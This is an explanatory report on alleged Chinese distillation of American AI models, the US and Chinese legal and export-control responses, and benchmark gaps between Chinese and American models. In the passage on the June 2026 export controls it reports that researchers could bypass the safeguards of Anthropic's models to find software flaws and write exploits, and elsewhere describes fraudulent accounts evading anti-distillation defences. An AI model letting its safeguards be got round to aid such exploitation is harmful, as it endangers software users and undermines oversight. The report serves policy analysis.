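The claim that Fable 5 shaped Kimi K3 is also uncertain. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made it on 22 July, six days after K3's release, when he accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation through a sophisticated internal platform (Quartz (2026)). Anthropic's September disclosure gives the claim only limited support. Anthropic said that one distillation case had involved Fable or the related Mythos models, but that Moonshot's redirected requests went mostly to Opus. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai, which gave up.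 The timing that Lambert pointed to also counts against the claim. The government may have information that Anthropic did not publish, but there is better support for the broader claim that Moonshot collected Claude's answers.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed that this does not mean the government directed them, and SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented the claim as an inference, without direct evidence. The inference is easy to accept for the latest campaigns, because American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July, but it is harder to judge for those in 2024 and 2025.

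### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The agencies also said DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said in the same technical report that this excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments on model designs, algorithms and data, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. DeepSeek therefore did not present it as the full cost of developing V3, though many people repeated it as if it were.

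Buying answers from American models would have added little to DeepSeek's costs. A million long answers would cost about $160,000, or 3% of DeepSeek's figure, even at the late-2026 price of the best American models. The omission is large only if the "true cost" includes what American companies spent to build the models that produced the answers. It is reasonable to point out who paid for that research, but DeepSeek was calculating something else.

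### What Chinese researchers have published

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence doesn't depend on American companies' records, and anyone who reads Chinese can check the public documents.

The review found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies had written software to automate it and were employing specialists to prepare the material. The most direct evidence is a paper by Alibaba researchers on training Qwen models with GPT-4's output. That paper and ByteDance's admission about its early work on Doubao show that large Chinese companies have trained on the output of American models.

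But the papers mostly describe small models and modest amounts of data, and the researchers published their methods. They do not confirm that Alibaba later ran thousands of fraudulent accounts or used Claude's reasoning in its flagship models. Some of the research may not have broken any rule, because OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models has exceptions.

Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. In January 2026, eight agencies included it in guidance on AI for manufacturing, where small, cheap models are useful. One person familiar with the discussions said that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins. They would have little reason to ask unless some of them were near that line.

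### Replies from China

Chinese officials have called the accusations false and argued that distillation is normal. On 27 July 2026, after American officials threatened sanctions, the Commerce Ministry said that the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard. It argued that Chinese models followed American ones too quickly to depend on distillation, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

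The timing argument is somewhat persuasive if the teacher model was released shortly before a model such as K3, but it does not rule out training on older American models.

The ministry was right that American laboratories learn from Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, notes that the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could use them lawfully. Anthropic's complaint is about companies that opened accounts under false identities to get a service it refuses to sell them.

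After the September advisory, the ministry again said that the accusations had no basis, and called distillation a neutral technique used by companies worldwide (The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Nobody with access to the companies' training records has publicly contradicted the specific figures, but a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing, whether or not the accusations are true.

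Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. A US official told Reuters that at the July meetings in Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials made no firm commitments.

### The accusers' interests

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, some of which sell similar services for much less, and it is preparing to go public. It wants the government's help against distillation, which existing export controls do not cover, as Osmonbekov (2026) explained in Fortune. It had also long supported limits on chip sales to China, and in its February disclosure it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too. OpenAI likewise sent its memo to a committee that was already looking for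 ways to restrain Chinese companies.

These interests give both companies a reason to publicise the problem and choose the most alarming figures. They also have a reason not to invent figures, because such disclosures can embarrass them in front of future shareholders. Anthropic, for example, had to admit that one competitor obtained 151 million exchanges despite its defences.

CyberScoop pointed out that American developers also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say AI companies trained on their work without permission. The lawsuits weaken the developers' moral case against Chinese companies more than their factual case that those companies trained on American models.

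### Can outsiders check?

Anthropic has described its methods and given examples, but it has not released the request logs that would let independent researchers reproduce its attribution. Outsiders have to look for traces of training on American models in the Chinese models.

Kimi has sometimes identified itself as Claude, according to an opinion article in China-US Focus. This is weak evidence. A model may pick up this habit from Claude's answers on the public internet. Kimi also works inside tools made for Claude, and the built-in instructions in those tools may state that the model is Claude. If Moonshot was redirecting requests, the reply may have come from Claude itself.

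The redirection is easier to test because Moonshot has published K3's weights. A researcher can run the model independently and compare its answers with those from Moonshot's paid service. A mismatch would suggest that another model was answering, but a match today would not show which model was answering last summer.

Tests for distillation itself are still limited. *Watermark Basins* (2026) presents a method that uses only API access to detect whether a developer trained its model on the outputs of a particular "teacher" model. It works only if the teacher's owner watermarked those outputs beforehand with a hidden statistical pattern. The test is weaker if the developer rewrote the teacher's answers before training, fine-tuned its own model further afterward, or distilled a different subject from the one the examiner asks about. A laboratory building a flagship model would probably do at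 least one of these in its normal work.

Other tests compare the models' weights. These can detect a copied or modified model, but not one trained on another model's output, because that training copies no weights. Similar behaviour is ambiguous evidence. *TokenPrint* (2026) notes that developers often disclose their training data incompletely, and that models with separate origins may have learned from much of the same text.

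### From collected answers to a better model

Collected answers improve a developer's released models only if the developer keeps them, trains on them and uses the result in a release. Anthropic says that Alibaba did all of this, and that Claude's reasoning went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

Anthropic may know more about this training than its position suggests. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write the software for distilling Claude and to start and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could see part of SenseTime's training process directly. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal training systems, and Anthropic may have learned about Qwen the same way, though it has not said so.

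Measuring the benefit would require training the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and only the Chinese developer can do that for its own flagship. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes a benefit likely, but doesn't show how large it was for Qwen or Kimi.

The scale of the campaigns doesn't show how much distillation helped either, because distillation is cheap. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Moonshot would distil Claude even if doing so helped only a little (Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*). He thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. Both judged from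 K3's performance and had no access to Moonshot's training records.

The best sign that Chinese developers benefit from distilling American models is the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had no obvious interest in spreading that story, but it comes from one unnamed person, and the delay had other causes.

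## What have Washington and Beijing done to control access to models?

In early December 2026 neither government had a general ban on Chinese companies' use of American models. Washington controls exports of the chips that models run on. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two American models, but the ban lasted less than three weeks. It has threatened Chinese developers with sanctions over distillation but has not imposed any. Beijing requires anyone offering a chatbot to the Chinese public to register it, which keeps foreign chatbots off the market. It has also begun to restrict exports of Chinese AI technology.

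### Why chip law does not reach a model used online

American export law applies when someone sends a controlled item abroad, passes it from one foreign country to another, or shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. Shipping an Nvidia processor to Shanghai is an export. But when an engineer in Shanghai queries a model in Virginia, the model's weights and the processors running it stay in Virginia, and only text crosses the border.

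The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export if the provider kept the source code and underlying technology to itself. Companies have relied on those advisory opinions ever since, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

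The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to restrict what China and other adversaries can reach through cloud services (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the bureau needs new powers to regulate remote use. The November rule on overseas data centres avoids the need for such powers by attaching conditions to chip sales, and does not cover the use of American models.

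Sending a copy of a model's weights abroad is closer to an ordinary export than answering questions from users abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Even that rule would not have restricted customers in China who only sent questions to a model in the United States.

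### What each blacklist forbids

American politicians often propose "blacklisting" a Chinese developer, but the available measures do very different things.

| Measure | What it forbids | Would it stop the company using an American model online? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list (Pentagon) | Defence Department contracts with the company, and from mid-2027 indirect purchases of its products | No |
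| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Sending the company controlled goods, software or technology without a licence | Probably not, on the bureau's older view of remote use |
| Blocking sanctions (the president) | Almost any dealing between the company and Americans | Yes |

The Section 1260H list also damages a company's reputation by labelling it part of China's military sector. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argued that this could put off investors and universities in other countries. But OpenAI and Google could lawfully sell to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent while all three parents were on the list.

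The Entity List has more force, and to add a company officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. The bureau listed Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI. The listing did not keep Z.ai away from American models. Anthropic later attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to the company, all from the summer of 2026.

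Listing a developer for distillation would therefore punish it mainly by making chips harder to buy. The developer would lose any chance of buying the H200 processors that Washington has been willing to license, but it could still rent chips abroad through intermediaries. Some Chinese technology companies have also set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, according to the risk-intelligence firm Kharon.

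Blocking sanctions would cut off the API too, because an American provider could no longer take the company's money or serve it. They would also affect Americans who use Chinese models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) warned of hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. If Washington blocked Moonshot, Harvey, whose legal model is a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, would need to know whether it could keep using weights it had already downloaded.

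### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

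The letter was not about distillation. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarised, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

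On 26 June the US government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, including their foreign staff, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, DW reported.

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that certain transactions need a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never applied one to every foreigner in the world. Lawfare described the episode as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

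Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. To use either, the department had to treat access through an API as a release of controlled technology, which contradicts its three advisory opinions. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggested that the export regulations were poorly suited to this use. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

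The dispute matters for Chinese companies even though the order did not target them specifically. If the department's reading is right, it could stop OpenAI from serving Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary without a new law, by sending OpenAI a letter naming that customer. OpenAI could comply with such a letter much more easily than with the June order, because it already knows which companies hold its corporate accounts. The letter would be less effective against accounts opened under false names.

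### The White House memo of April 2026

Washington has been more cautious about distillation itself. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo, NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models.

In the memo, the administration commits to telling American companies what it knows about the campaigns, helping them coordinate, and developing advice on defences with them. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign companies accountable. The memo imposes no penalty and does not require American providers to do anything.

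Better coordination among American companies could still help. A distiller that loses its Claude accounts can move to Gemini, and Google would find it sooner if Anthropic passed on the distiller's payment details and network addresses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have exchanged some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But their lawyers worry that sharing more could break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate information sharing.

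In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Tom Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, compared the promised steps to the ineffective ones Washington had taken over two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. He thought the memo's main omission was chip controls, and suggested they were left out because President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in just over two weeks.

The State Department followed the memo with a cable telling American diplomats to raise distillation with their host governments, and it sent a formal complaint to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai read the memo as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress and especially its open-source models.

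### Two bills on model theft

Two bills in Congress would go further than the memo. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, in the House on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) from IAPS, a think tank that supports action against distillation. On 5 August Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim introduced a similar bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, with one more sponsor from each party. Neither is law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

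Both bills target "model extraction attacks", which they define as extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose of the extraction from the volume and pattern of requests, from coordinated accounts, or from a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same evidence to identify distillers.

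Under the bills, the government would have 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out such attacks or supplied the accounts, and would publish a list of the attackers. The bills differ on what happens next.

| | House bill (as introduced) | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee votes on whether to add the company | The Commerce Department must add the company |
| Attacks that count for the Entity List | Those after the first assessment | Past and future ones |
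| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them |
| Way out | No sanctions needed | A waiver, if the president certifies the national interest to Congress |

Under the House text, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would not trigger a vote on the Entity List, because they came before any assessment. The president could still use them as grounds for sanctions. Senator Bill Hagerty's office said in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) that the Senate bill would "authorize" penalties, but the bill's text requires them unless the president grants a waiver.

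*From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published before the Senate bill, argued for letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions, because a president who can delay them, or drop them if a company stops distilling, has something to bargain with. That is a good argument if the president is willing to use the power. This administration has been reluctant to use it, and the Senate bill would at least require it to explain why to Congress.

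The Center for Data Innovation (2026), another think tank, objected that the House bill relied too heavily on terms of service. These are private contracts that companies can change whenever they like, and they often forbid harmless things. The centre wanted Congress to penalise only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

The objection is persuasive. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team trained a Qwen model on only about 5,000 of o1's answers and published its methods. If OpenAI's terms prohibited that use, the bills' wording would cover the project, and the university could be put on the same list as a company with 25,000 fake accounts. An American company that did the same would face no penalty under either bill, because both apply only to foreigners.

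### Theft, breach of contract or neither?

The House bill's title describes unauthorised distillation as theft, while China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation a neutral technique. Under current American law, the easiest case to make against unauthorised distillation is breach of contract.

A customer who opens an account accepts terms that forbid training a competing model on the outputs. Winning a lawsuit would be harder than showing a breach of those terms, because the provider would have to prove who was behind the account and how much it had lost. A distiller that paid full price for a million answers has given the provider about $160,000, and the harm comes later, if customers switch to the model trained on those answers. A judgment would also be difficult to collect from a company whose assets are in China.

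Copyright gives the provider little help, because American copyright protects works by human authors and a model's answer usually has no human author. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer, so the provider is objecting to how the customer uses the customer's own text.

Trade-secret law is the most plausible basis for calling it theft. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An ordinary answer hardly qualifies, because the provider sells answers to the public, but hidden reasoning is a better candidate. OpenAI has said it stopped an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and traced part of the attempt to people with ties to Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

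The provider must also show that the distiller used improper means. The federal statute counts misrepresentation as improper but specifically allows reverse engineering, working out how a product functions by studying it. A distiller does something close to reverse engineering, but often from an account opened under a false name, and a court would have to decide which matters more. *The Case for Imposing Costs*, which favours sanctions, called it a novel question whether extracted outputs are trade secrets at all. The law is unclear enough that IAPS wants Congress to declare that model extraction is connected to trade-secret theft, which would make an existing sanctions law available.

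Prosecutors could instead use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer do not break that law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, so an honest customer who trains on the outputs probably could not be prosecuted under it. Someone who uses stolen credentials, or returns under a new identity after a ban, is more likely to have broken the law. But the United States could not easily bring a defendant in China to trial.

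American developers have also trained on other people's writing, sometimes against the wishes of the owners of the websites they copied it from. Elon Musk said in February 2026 that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". *The Case for Imposing Costs* replied that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the developers did not use tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The first point has some force, since American developers have much less chance of collecting damages from a Chinese laboratory. But neither point shows that distillation is theft. The Entity List and sanctions rest on national security and do not require distillation to be theft, which is probably why supporters of penalties prefer them to lawsuits.

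### Threats and talks

A panel of US government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but in the summer of 2026 the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

American officials raised distillation at the July talks in Chengdu but got no firm commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese developers could face sanctions. On 27 July China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations, and the state newspaper reported the dispute under the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat*. In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in their joint advisory, again without imposing penalties.

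The US had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), and no report of a later listing or sanction had appeared by early December. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, but for a different reason.

The administration has had reasons to wait. China can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and the United States has little capacity to refine. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* described how Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively. Zhou also pointed to a suggestion by David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, that the companies' own defences might make immediate government action less necessary.

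Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent was planning to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency line with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to the Los Angeles Times. After the summit Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted, gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this would not affect the competition between the two countries (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The announced results did not cover distillation or Chinese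 companies' access to American models.

### How Beijing keeps foreign chatbots out

China's registration rule for chatbots is part of its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which also apply to foreign companies that serve the Chinese public from abroad. The measures forbid content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Regulators can require companies to explain where their training data came from and how their systems work. If a foreign service does not comply with the measures, regulators can have it blocked.

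An American developer would therefore have to censor its model and open it to inspection before selling a chatbot in China. OpenAI and Anthropic have not tried. Apple uses ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere, but Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba as a partner for its AI features in China.

The measures do not cover internal use, so Beijing has relied on warnings to discourage engineers from using Claude Code at work. In the summer of 2026, after reports of the hidden check for users in China, the authorities issued a security warning describing Claude Code as a back door. A warning puts pressure on employers without a formal ban, and Alibaba had its own reasons to forbid the tool.

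Chinese police also acted against relay services that summer, and the registration rule let them do so without a new law. Closing relays serves both governments. It helps keep Claude out of China, as Anthropic wants, and helps Beijing know which models the public is using. But Qian found that most small relays escaped punishment.

None of these measures prohibits distillation, which official guidance encourages for manufacturing. A company can follow that guidance without a foreign account by distilling Qwen or DeepSeek.

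### How Beijing is starting to control exports

Beijing has also become more cautious about letting China's best models go abroad. The Commerce Ministry has held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their models. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November, but that doesn't show that the ministry told it to, because a company that wants to charge for its best model also has a commercial reason to keep the weights closed.

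On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but would not cover foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or an API. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

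Under those terms, a German company could keep running Kimi K3, because Moonshot has already published its weights. It could also send requests to a Chinese model hosted in Beijing. But Alibaba might need a licence to install a closed model in a Frankfurt data centre, depending on whether the model used a listed technology. A future open-weight release that used one would go through the simpler process. Many foreign companies build on Chinese models and would be affected by how simple that process turns out to be.

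The controls are still a draft, but until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

### Different aims, similar controls

Both governments now try to control the AI technology that enters their countries as well as what leaves. Washington's export controls are meant to preserve the American lead and keep advanced computing away from China's military. Congress is also considering limits on the American government's use of Chinese models. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would stop the Defence Department from buying or using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning or distillation. A separate House proposal, the China FIREWALL Act,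 would ban restricted models and software built on them across the federal government. Harvey could then lose federal customers for using Kimi K3, even though it runs its own adapted copy.

Beijing's controls on what enters China mostly protect its hold over public information and its companies' data. It has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, to create demand for Chinese chips. Its export controls have to serve two conflicting aims. Chinese developers gain users and influence abroad by releasing free models, but every release also gives foreign competitors, including American ones, a model they can study and distil. The exemptions in the October draft suggest that Beijing does not want to give up those users and that influence.

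Beijing's draft would leave remote access unrestricted, and Washington has again left it unrestricted since lifting the June controls. ByteDance can therefore still buy GPT through Microsoft without breaking either country's export rules, and an American company can pay to use Kimi. But Washington has already shown that it can interrupt such access with a single letter, so a Chinese company that builds a product on an American model has to plan for losing it suddenly.

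## How far behind American models are Chinese ones, and why?

The best Chinese models of 2026 trail the best American ones by about three months on broad public benchmarks, and by six to eight months in cybersecurity and on some tests that developers can't see in advance. A shortage of compute is the best explanation for the lag. Distillation probably shortens it, but nobody has measured by how much.

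### Three months, six months or 18 points

Sebastian Raschka, who researches language models, put open-weight models about three months behind closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). According to a Japanese summary of Gigazine's report, when a developer publishes a model's weights, Raschka counts the days since the release of a closed model that had already scored at least as high. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. The lag then grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

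Raschka scores every model on one fixed scale, the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis estimates from all its tests. In early December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on it and K3.1 Pro 337. Scores on the firm's main index are harder to compare over time because the tests in it keep changing. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the main index and K3.1 Pro 47, a gap of 18 points. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap between the best open-weight models and the leader, GPT-5.5, at six points in April. But the firm switched to different tests in between, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* noted, so the gap has not necessarily tripled.

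In October, the research group Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity alone. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). In a joint American and British test of cyberattack ability in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

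Raschka's and Epoch AI's estimates are for open-weight models, not Chinese models specifically. The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so the gap for Chinese models is similar, but neither estimate covers closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

### One model, two months behind or eight

The disagreement is clearest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which several groups tested in the spring of 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about level with American models released two months earlier. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb estimated a gap of 2.2 months (*How far behind is open-source AI?*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity and found them similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The US government's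 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4 Pro about eight months behind.

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the test results, with five fields weighted equally. It reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

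The gap varies enormously from one kind of task to another.

| CAISI test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 79% | 46% |
| Repairing software (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science (public) | 96% | 90% |
| University mathematics contest (public) | 96% | 96% |

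Anyone who relies mainly on the results at the bottom of this table will conclude that DeepSeek has nearly caught up. CAISI may be biased in the other direction. It is part of the Commerce Department, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that it probably has a political agenda. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

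Part of the disagreement is about how to count the lag. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The lag is more than eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, or five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI counts in the second way and uses a generous standard for a match. It resamples the benchmark results many times and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. By this standard, the lag averaged four months for January to May 2026, or six months if the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

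### Private tests, private models and real work

Public benchmarks probably make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or its questions can leak into their training data. American developers also train for public tests, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do so more aggressively.

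These comparisons also leave out models that nobody outside the developer can test. American laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models, so Chinese models are probably further behind the best American ones than the comparisons show. How much further is unknown, and Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too.

Results on practical work fall in the middle. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the longest tasks, by human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used METR's data to put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. By Mozilla's figures, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so even a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times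 as long as the best open model can. Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind in July, and at least four. Kimi K3's benchmark scores came from running it at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than the American models used on similar tests.

The smallest published gap is the 2.7% in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which The Next Web (2026) described as a collapse in the American lead. The figure comes from Arena's user votes in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The percentage means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By the standard formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That lead is small, but users may not notice a difference in ability if they mostly ask questions that both models can answer.

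### The gap since DeepSeek's R1

By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64, which looks like steady progress. AISI's cybersecurity tests also suggest the gap has narrowed, from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months in 2026.

Other measures suggest that the gap has widened. R1 came within five points of the top American models on Arena in February 2025, while ByteDance was 39 points behind a year later. Epoch AI put the average lag for open models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months in early 2026. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries also diverge, although The Decoder pointed out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap. Epoch AI's direct comparison of the two countries found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven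 months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. That lag varied between four and 14 months, so it can appear to grow or shrink depending on the starting month.

CAISI's earlier evaluations help explain this. R1 solved 25.4% of a set of software repairs, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56.2% in November 2025, not far behind GPT-5's 63.0%. K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics contests. But it solved only 40.0% of a set of hacking challenges, no better than DeepSeek V3.1 a few months before, while GPT-5 solved 73.5% (CAISI). Chinese developers have caught up quickly on established tests, while American developers have moved ahead on harder ones. The overall lag has probably stayed between about three and eight months, with no clear trend.

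### Compute

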